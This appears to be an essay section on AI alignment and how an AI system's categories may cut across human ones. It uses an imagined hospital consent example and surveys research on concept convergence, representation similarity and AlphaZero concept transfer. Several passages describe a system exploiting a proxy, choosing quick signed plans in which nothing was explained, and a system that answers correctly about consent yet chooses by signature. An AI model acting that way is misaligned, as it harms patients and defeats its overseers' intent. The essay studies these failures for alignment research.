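Suppose a good plan is worth 1 and a bad plan 0. A translator who has to express this in the system's terms can give only one value to all signed plans and another to all unsigned ones. The values that minimize the total squared error are the class averages, 0.8 for signed plans and 0.2 for unsigned ones. For signed plans, a value of *v* gives an error of 40(1 − *v*)² + 10*v*², which is smallest at *v* = 0.8, and the same method gives 0.2 for unsigned plans.

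These averages are accurate for a plan drawn at random from either class, but the system does not choose at random. Suppose a proper explanation takes staff twenty minutes, while getting a signature without one takes five. If the system has to choose ten plans, it chooses signed ones because they have the higher value. Since it gives all signed plans the same value, it chooses the ten that take the least staff time, which are the ones in which nobody explained anything.

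| Signed plans chosen, cheapest first | Good plans, according to the averages | Good plans in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 30 | 24 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |

If the hospital had picked ten unsigned plans at random, it could have expected two good ones. So the system has done worse than a random choice from the class it values less. The loss shrinks as the system chooses more plans, and it disappears when the system has to take the whole class, the only case in which the average has to be right.

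*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result about a different error. A system that learns its reward from human choices may confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. In the paper's small constructed example, any policy that maximises the learned reward gets a true reward of −1, and even a slight confusion can be enough to cause this.

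The hospital example is a worst case, because all the quick signatures are among the bad plans, but it is plausible. Getting consent takes time mainly because explaining does, so a plan that skips the explanation is faster.

The same problem would arise in this example without cross-cutting kinds. If the system had a single class containing all hundred plans, "good" would nest inside it, and choosing by cost would go just as wrong. The harm comes from giving one value to a class that mixes good and bad cases when the system can still tell its members apart by cost. Cross-cutting kinds guarantee such a mixture, but kinds that are too coarse also produce it.

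### When the system draws a line that our values do not

A system may also have the opposite problem, where its model divides a human kind that our values leave undivided. Suppose the hospital's system learns that twenty of the fifty consenting patients would have refused if the surgeon had told them the chance of dying instead of the chance of surviving. The hospital could count all fifty plans as good, count only the other thirty, or give the twenty an intermediate value. All three options fit everything the staff have said, because they never distinguished the two groups.

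Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the same difficulty with diamonds. In its example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. When the agent discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The article compares this with asking whether chimpanzees are persons. We are used to valuing whole human minds, and chimpanzees have some of the parts and abilities of such minds but not others. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of those parts decides how much to care about chimpanzees, even if they didn't mean to.

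That seems right, and it shows a further limit of de Blanc's method. His map would assign carbon-14 to whichever old state it behaved most like, so carbon-14 would probably count as carbon. This may be a sensible answer about diamonds, but the method would have decided a question of value by resemblance, without anyone considering it.

An agent that could not revise its categories might do worse. Arbital describes an agent that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. If it saw the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms was simulating them. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

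People disagree about whether such questions have answers that a system could find. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant asks how anyone could guarantee a system's safety if no true boundary exists. Another replies that the true function need not cover every case, and that we can leave some unresolved, such as whether a diamond survives being taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule. The second view fits the history of "planet" better, since Ptolemaic usage left the moons of Jupiter undecided. But even if a question is left unresolved, the hospital's system must still either use the twenty doubtful plans or leave them out.

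*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that the system first extend our preferences using our meta-preferences, which are our preferences about how to extend them. Where these are ambiguous too, it should take a conservative mix of the possible extensions. In the hospital, it could start with the thirty plans that are good on every reading. This policy works well when there are enough undisputed options, but it helps much less when every option is disputed.

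### Translating the values into the system's kinds

One response to a mismatch is to translate human values into the system's categories as well as possible, as de Blanc tried to do. This requires categories fine enough that each contains only cases of equal value. Otherwise someone must prevent the system from choosing among the cases in a category, which is difficult if the system is built to make such choices.

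The hospital's system can do better than the averages suggest, because it also records time. Suppose the plans in which patients agree aloud also take twenty minutes, and the remaining unsigned plans take none. Then the phrase "takes twenty minutes" applies to exactly the fifty good plans. A translator who notices this can give those plans a value of 1 and the others 0, and the system will choose ten good plans.

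The translation fails on new plans. For example, a clerk might read the form aloud for twenty minutes in a language the patient does not speak. This plan fits the phrase but is not consent. The list of seven planets failed for Uranus in the same way. But Uranus existed regardless of the list, whereas a system that searches for plans can produce new ones, and it gains by finding any that meet the translated standard with less effort.

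*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. The system learns the reward from behaviour in existing environments, but may then change those environments so that the reward no longer applies. The paper also criticises assistance games, in which the system is uncertain about a person's utility function and learns more by interacting with them. It objects that these games assume the person has a utility function and are uncertain only about which one. The first criticism is strong against any translation that is never revised, but weaker where staff review new plans before anyone carries them out, because the reviewers can correct the translation when it goes wrong.

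### Keeping the human words as a second language

Another response is to leave the values in human terms and have the system learn those terms, as Kuhn's bilingual historian learns Aristotle's. The system would keep its own categories for prediction and use the human word "consent" to judge its plans. It can learn the word from examples, as a child learns "duck", so nobody has to define consent in terms of signatures and minutes.

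Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a learner has to take account of what the people it learns from have noticed. They imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

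Rane and colleagues turned this into a maze in which some squares of a block are passable, but some simulated walkers treat the whole block as a wall. In one scenario, a walker preferred a pink goal, but in two of three mazes it could reach that goal only through passable squares it took for wall. A standard learning program, which assumed that walkers knew the whole maze, inferred with confidence that the walker preferred the yellow goal. A program that inferred the walker's concepts and preferences together correctly identified the pink goal. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the second program's.

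They also bound the loss such a mistake can cause. If γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, *R* the largest reward, and *d* the largest difference between the real effects of an action and those the person imagines, the loss is at most γ*Rd*/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 the multiplier of *Rd* is 90, and for γ = 0.99 it is 9,900. The loss in most tasks may be far smaller. Alice lumps together locked and unlocked buildings, so her concepts are only coarser than the observer's, and the experiment does not test cross-cutting kinds. Still, it is good evidence that a system can misread people's values by assuming they share its categories.

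AI companies already rely heavily on human words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses mostly ordinary ethical vocabulary to describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and wants the model to recognise the best action in situations a rule would not anticipate. It expects the model's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default", because of the role of human text in the model's training. This is reasonable, since human writing contains far more information about consent than any list of signatures.

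But a system could learn a word without acting on it. A historian can use "phlogiston" correctly without believing in it. Similarly, a system might correctly answer whether the patient consented to each plan, yet still choose plans by whether they have a signature. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. So the response needs evidence of how the system chooses as well as what it can say.

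An AI system also needs the right information. If the hospital's records contain only signatures and minutes, no system could learn from them to recognise consent, whatever its vocabulary. Mastering the human word "consent" also won't let a system decide cases that the word's meaning leaves undecided, such as the twenty patients whose decision depended on the surgeon's phrasing.

### Working in a combined vocabulary

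People and the system could instead use both sets of kinds together. The hundred plans would fall into four classes: forty that are signed and good, ten that are only signed, ten that are only good, and forty that are neither. Staff can give the two good classes a value of 1 and the others 0, which expresses their values exactly. They can also say things that neither vocabulary could express alone, such as that a signature is worth little when the signer hasn't read the plan.

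*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes a version of this. It argues that people who look inside a model tend to see familiar concepts, although a machine's concept of sentiment, for example, differs from the human one. It proposes coining new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn and some for machine concepts that people should learn. The paper pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, but whether the sets share any concepts is independent of whether any of their concepts cut across each other. The paper also predicts, however, that concepts that look shared will differ on closer inspection, and new words would help there.

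To use a combined vocabulary, someone must sort cases by both standards. Staff could do this for a hundred plans in an afternoon. But each yes-or-no category the system adds can double the number of classes, so twenty categories allow 1,048,576. Nobody can assign values to so many classes one at a time. Many of the classes will also divide human kinds in ways people have no settled view on.

A more modest approach is to add words only as a task requires them. *Alignment Games* (2026) offers a framework in which a person and an AI system expose and repair differences between their concepts while they work together. The aim is to understand each other well enough for the task, which is close to Kindi's view of translation as solving a particular problem. A nurse who notices that a form was signed but not read could introduce the distinction between signing and understanding without waiting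 for a complete vocabulary. The approach depends on someone noticing the problem in time, so it suits shared work better than decisions a system makes by itself.

### Whether a no-overlap principle applies to AI systems

Kuhn's no-overlap principle probably does not restrict an AI system's internal categories. A neural network represents its input with many numbers, and a photograph can activate features for dogs, pets and wet fur together. The network's design does not require any of these categories to contain another.

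Kuhn's worry about conflicting expectations does not carry over easily to neural networks either. A network can combine many features into one prediction and learn how much weight to give each. Suppose it has learned that animals that suckle their young almost never lay eggs, and that animals with a duck's bill do. It can then predict that the platypus lays eggs without redesigning its categories.

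Kuhn's no-overlap principle is also part of his account of a community's shared lexicon, and a feature inside a network is not a word that people share. When a system writes in English, however, it uses human kind terms with human readers, so the principle applies as strongly as it does between people, though that may not be very strongly.

Letting features overlap freely even makes translation easier. The definability result applies to a vocabulary that puts each thing into exactly one class, and overlapping features divide things much more finely. "Signed" and "takes twenty minutes" cross-cut, but together they separated all the good plans from the bad ones, which "signed" could not do alone. The more such features a system has, the better the chance that some combination matches a human kind on the known cases.

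The remaining difficulties do not depend on Kuhn's principle. Someone has to find the right combination, which may be too complicated for people to check. A combination that fits every known case may fail on new ones, as the twenty-minute rule did. Even a system that has learned the human concept accurately may not use it when choosing what to do. This last difficulty has no counterpart in Kuhn's work, because he assumed that astronomers who had learned the Copernican lexicon and accepted the theory would use it.

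### Whether human and AI categories would be rivals

Cross-cutting classifications can coexist when they serve different interests. Khalidi applied this idea to the mind, citing John Dupré's suggestion that neurobiology is mostly about how people work, while everyday psychology is about what they do. If so, neither has to replace the other. Similarly, a hospital could use "signed" to predict paperwork and "consented" to judge whether it may operate, without having to decide which classification is correct.

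Some AI categories will compete with human ones because they serve the same interest. If a system sorted patients in a way that predicted recovery better than doctors' diagnoses, doctors would have good reason to adopt its classes. But hospital staff do not use the word "consent" only to make predictions. Even if signatures predicted everything the hospital measures, from complaints to length of stay, that would be no reason to replace consent with signatures.

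Interests also affect how far the two sets of categories are likely to differ. *Condensation*, Abram Demski's 2025 account of a theory by Sam Eisenstat, describes an imaginary information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the manager wants the clerks to fetch as little text as possible, so material that several answers share, such as the basics of differential equations, goes into a notebook of its own. These shared notebooks represent concepts. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect sets of notebooks for the same questions must approximately correspond, even though, as *A summary of condensation* notes, the division of a world model into concepts often looks arbitrary. Two people who had organised their knowledge this well could translate between their concepts, and could also acquire new concepts that nobody can define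 in terms of the old ones.

The theorem is encouraging, but its conditions are hard to meet. Demski points out that some data do not allow a nearly perfect arrangement, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. The theory also assumes that both sides want answers to the same questions. The hospital's staff ask whether the patient understood and agreed, while the system in the example has only had to work out which plans end in a signature and how long they take, so Eisenstat's result gives no reason to expect their concepts to match.

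Two classifications can be compatible as descriptions and still conflict over a decision. The staff and the system could agree on every fact about the hundred plans, including which patients consented. But if the hospital can carry out only ten, it still matters whether the system chooses them by signature or by consent.

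## Whether AI systems' categories do cut across human ones

The hospital's system is imaginary. The categories of real AI systems are harder to identify than those of Ptolemaic astronomers, who wrote down which bodies they counted as planets. A neural network contains no such list. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) looks for the categories implicit in ChatGPT's answers, such as living organisms and inanimate objects. It warns that, strictly speaking, a language model does not use an ontology in either of the senses the paper distinguishes.

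Researchers have to reconstruct a model's categories, usually from its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words or pictures. Most then calculate how similar two sets of embeddings are. A low score does not show that two kinds cut across each other, because to do that they must share some items and each must also include items the other lacks.

### When one agent's concepts must fit another's

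*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when translation between two agents is certain to work. The agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same observations but use different models. Each model has a latent variable, which the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, the colour of a bicycle explains why separate patches of a photograph of it look alike. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. If it is, Bob's classification refines Alice's, so no two of their classes cross-cut.

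The theorem concerns two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and has three conditions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
- Mediation: once an agent knows the value of its own latent, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. This has to hold for both agents.
- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, and so is *X*₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Given agreement and mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Redundancy is sufficient because if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal Alice's latent, they share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases.

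Temperature is a good example. We can work it out from any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk by examining another some distance away. The conditions need to hold only approximately. In one worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches, and someone who has seen the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. (A fair toss has one bit of uncertainty.) The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits.

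Natural latents do not always exist, and without them two agents can make identical predictions and still have cross-cutting kinds. Suppose *X*₁ is a photograph of the front of a bicycle and *X*₂ is one of the back. Both show the frame's colour, but each shows only one tyre, and the tyres go flat independently. Alice's latent is the colour plus the front tyre's state, and Bob's is the colour plus the back tyre's state. Both latents satisfy mediation. But "red with a flat front tyre" and "red with a flat back tyre" cross-cut, because a red bicycle with two flat tyres belongs to both kinds and one with a single flat tyre belongs to only one. Alice and Bob can still translate "red", which is natural.

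If a category fails the conditions, its translation is not guaranteed but may still succeed, since Bob might happen to keep track of both tyres. A patient's consent, for instance, is not natural over the form and the conversation, because nobody can tell from the form alone whether the patient consented, but a system might still represent it.

Wentworth and Lorell think people and AI systems mostly converge on the same concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise. They also cite a well-known hypothesis about neural networks that has since been challenged.

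### Whether networks converge on one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. It proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger networks have longer embeddings, and with a fixed number of test items, longer embeddings match better by chance. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers give 144 chances of a high score, while two of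 48 layers give 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with the caption for a bridge, and recalculated the score many times. They then counted only similarity above what shuffled items typically produce. After this correction, convergence largely disappeared from measures of the whole arrangement. Vision and language models still overlapped significantly in which items were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. The neighbour measure is less prone to the first error because its chance level does not depend on the length of the embeddings. If each item has ten neighbours among a thousand others, unrelated networks will share about 1 per cent of them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that better models tend to be more alike only on the neighbour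 measure.

Two systems can agree about which items are neighbours and still have kinds that cut across each other. Suppose both arrange nine shades in the same order from blue to green, but one draws the line between blue and green after the third shade and the other draws it after the fifth. The first system's green and the second system's blue then cross-cut, because they share the fourth and fifth shades and each contains shades that the other lacks.

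The hypothesis also has conceptual problems. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states it as the claim that all methods converge to the same representation "up to some transform", so its strength depends on which transformations are allowed. If any reversible transformation is allowed, two systems that tell the same items apart count as agreeing, however differently they group them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share a semantic structure but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that representations cannot converge to the hypothesis's underlying reality because that reality is not itself a representation.

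*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on correlation cannot solve the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state of a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent the kind "horse or cow on a dark night" and make no mistakes. The correlations are the same either way. This objection matters most here because the two readings assign different extensions to the same state, and determining whether two kinds cross-cut requires knowing their extensions.

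All this evidence consists of similarity scores, and most of it compares networks with one another. Networks could converge on a set of kinds that no human uses.

### Comparing models with human judgements

Psychologists have collected 4.7 million human judgements about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes how to give a model the same task. The researchers find the two pictures whose embeddings are most alike, count the third as the model's choice, and calculate how often that choice matches the person's.

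A mismatch between a model and people in this task is weak evidence that the model has unfamiliar kinds, because the model may be using a different human classification. People have many overlapping classifications and choose one depending on the other objects present. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine.

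The results also depend on how researchers question the model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated distances between concepts from GPT-3 in three ways and compared them with three human measures. Distances based on the features that GPT-3 listed for each concept explained 78 to 89 per cent of the variation in the human measures, while distances based on its direct ratings of pairs explained only 14 to 51 per cent. GPT-3 is long out of date, but how similar a model seems to people can still depend on the questions it is asked. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared 4,442 word meanings and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on aspects such as emotion, and less well on sensation and movement. This too is a difference in scores, which doesn't show where the models draw the boundaries between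 kinds.

*Asking without Telling* (2020), an older study, comes closer to recovering actual classes. It trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question from the embeddings of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, but made it sort the items into unlabelled subclasses first. Some subclasses matched familiar categories, such as people's names. Others seem to refine familiar categories, by separating large numbers from small ones or dividing the roles words play in a sentence more finely than usual.

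### Sorting a thousand words

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared people's and language models' whole classifications of the same items. They took 1,049 words in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from three classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. For each of more than 40 language models, they grouped the words' embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched those categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

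Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Some much older and simpler word embeddings did about as well as modern language models. So a model can apparently learn the broad human categories just from which words occur together.

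A score of 0.55 also leaves plenty of disagreement. This can't come only from subdividing the human categories, because that would produce more than 34 classes. But a model could both split and merge human categories without cross-cutting any of them. If it split the birds into two clusters and merged fruit with vegetables, each cluster would still contain, fall within, or share no members with any given human category. With this many items and a score this far from 1, some clusters almost certainly do cross-cut human categories. The score doesn't show which ones, or whether the overlaps involve many words or only one.

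The clusters are also doubtful evidence of the models' own kinds, because the clustering procedure always draws as many boundaries as researchers request, even if the model doesn't use them. Some mismatches also result from the psychologists' data rather than from errors by the model. Their list of birds includes the bat as an atypical example, so a model that kept bats out of its bird cluster would apparently score lower.

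Shani and colleagues found a larger difference within the categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. To test whether models do too, the researchers measured how close each word's embedding is to its category name's embedding, and compared the resulting order with human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. This difference is neither cross-cutting nor refinement, since two people can agree exactly on which animals are birds and disagree about which are typical. But it matters for Kuhn's account, in which people learn "duck" from typical ducks and then apply the word to animals that resemble them. Systems that judge resemblance differently might classify familiar birds the same way but a new one differently.

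The paper's most striking conclusion is that models compress information more efficiently than people do. The method seems to partly explain this result. The efficiency measure rewards clusters whose members have similar embeddings, and the clustering procedure looks for such clusters, so human categories were likely to score worse. The researchers also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings they couldn't access, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

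### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposes coining new words, on the premise that human and machine concepts differ. It argues that machines with superhuman skills will widen this gap, against the view that the gap will close as models improve. Its example is the program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 game of Go surprised the best human players. But the paper concedes that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, though the description would be long and clumsy. Its argument is therefore about convenience, and is much weaker than Kuhn's claim about translation.

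Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea of new words on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only its embedding until requests containing the word produced a certain kind of answer, such as a flattering or a one-sentence one. The seven words closed, on average, 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the intended ones.

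They also asked the model what each new word meant, and had another model turn its replies into an English instruction. The instruction closed 83 per cent of the gap on average when it replaced the new word. By this measure English translates the new words rather well, as expected given that the researchers had started from English descriptions such as "short answer".

Single-word synonyms did much worse, but one had a surprising effect. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers, and when the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from 43 sentences to 16 on average. Gemini, a larger model, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. People have the concept of a short answer but use another word for it, so this is a mismatch of words rather than kinds, like the case of the English speakers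 who swap "cup" and "bowl".

One further experiment does contain a strict case of cross-cutting, although the researchers do not present it as one. They trained a word for "likely" answers, meaning answers that Gemini would find more probable than a reference answer. This kind comes from a machine's probabilities, and it cuts across the human kind "short answer":

| Request | Short answers | Likely answers | What follows |
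|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with examples | 92% | 52% | At least 40% are short but not likely |
| Numerical and likely, with the new words | 4% | 24% | At least 20% are likely but not short |
| Short and likely, with the new words | 66% | 74% | At least 39% are both |

The example also shows that cross-cutting may matter little. "More probable for Gemini than the reference answer" defines the machine's kind in plain English, even for answers nobody has written yet. But people who know the definition still cannot recognise a likely answer by reading it. Even Gemma learned the kind better from training than from examples. It produced likely answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when given five examples instead.

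### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Kuhn held that people can learn kinds that they cannot translate. An experiment with chess players partly tests this claim. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from the activity of its network, which is good evidence that its concepts and human ones converge.

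Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero searches many continuations of a game before it moves. The researchers compared continuations it selected with ones it rejected, and treated any direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished them at every step as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if they could use examples of it to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

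They also required the concepts to be new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and kept the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games. This tests novelty only indirectly, because it compares how AlphaZero represents its own games with how it represents human games, and does not measure how grandmasters represent either.

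Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts for them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
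| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this only a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Teaching other grandmasters with unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out. The researchers included such a comparison when they taught the weaker program, and there the examples of the concept worked better.

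If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples and without a definition, as Kuhn thought children learn "duck". That supports half of his claim, but the evidence is weak for the other half, that nobody could have translated the concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice worthwhile. Ordinary chess vocabulary is enough to explain this plan, and the grandmaster who saw it had no trouble discussing it.

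It is much harder to say what that puzzle has in common with the others in its group. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but they admit that their description may not capture it fully. Explanations of the individual positions, like a list of planets, give no rule for classifying the next one. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so the examples may have conveyed something that the description leaves out. A different description might still have conveyed it.

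The researchers also did not show that AlphaZero's concepts cut across human ones. They found links between this concept and familiar ones such as "space", the amount of the board a player controls, but they did not count the positions that fall under both. Their explanation is that AlphaZero and human players give different weight to much the same considerations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes an example that fits this explanation. A grandmaster failed to find AlphaZero's move in a position where the program left its king in the centre and advanced a pawn on the other side of the board. Human players learn to bring the king to safety early, but a player could agree with them about which kings are safe and still give safety a different weight.

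### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would have people and an AI system sort the same items, and would then compare each human kind with each of the system's classes. The invented counts below show the possible results for the human kind "bird" and a class that overlaps with it.

| In both | Only in "bird" | Only in the system's class | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | The two coincide |
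| 12 | 8 | 0 | The system's class subdivides "bird" |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | The system's class is broader |
| 14 | 6 | 5 | The two cross-cut |

People and the system should each choose how many classes to make, because fixing the number can create mismatches that would not otherwise arise. Under the strict definition, a couple of misplaced animals are enough to make two classifications cross-cut, so researchers would need to know how often two people disagree, or how often one person sorts the animals differently on different days. Only mismatches beyond that level would point to a difference between people and the system.

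Some test items should force a choice between rival classifications. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), models picked the odd one out from a set in which one object had a unique shape and another a unique colour. Shape and colour cross-cut, so each choice showed which classification the model was using. The models relied more on shape in sets of three than in larger sets, so a test of categories would have to repeat the same comparison in several formats.

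Unfamiliar items matter most, because two classifications that agree on every known case may differ on a new one, such as Uranus when it was discovered. Researchers could use newly described animals or invented objects. People will disagree with each other about how to classify some of these, and a mismatch with the system on those items is little evidence that its categories cut across human ones.

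Researchers could learn more about a language model's categories from how it generalises than from asking it to sort items by name, which would mostly test its command of English. For example, they could tell the model that robins and bats carry an invented virus and ask which other animals probably carry it. The animals it picks would indicate which kinds it treats as projectible, whatever it calls them. This test needs only the model's answers, so it would also work on closed systems.

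Researchers with access to a network's internals can also check whether it acts on a category. In 2023, Schut and colleagues did this for some familiar chess themes. When they strengthened the direction in AlphaZero's activations that represented a theme, it solved more of the puzzles that depended on that theme. The same intervention could show whether a system that describes its choices in human terms makes them using a different classification.
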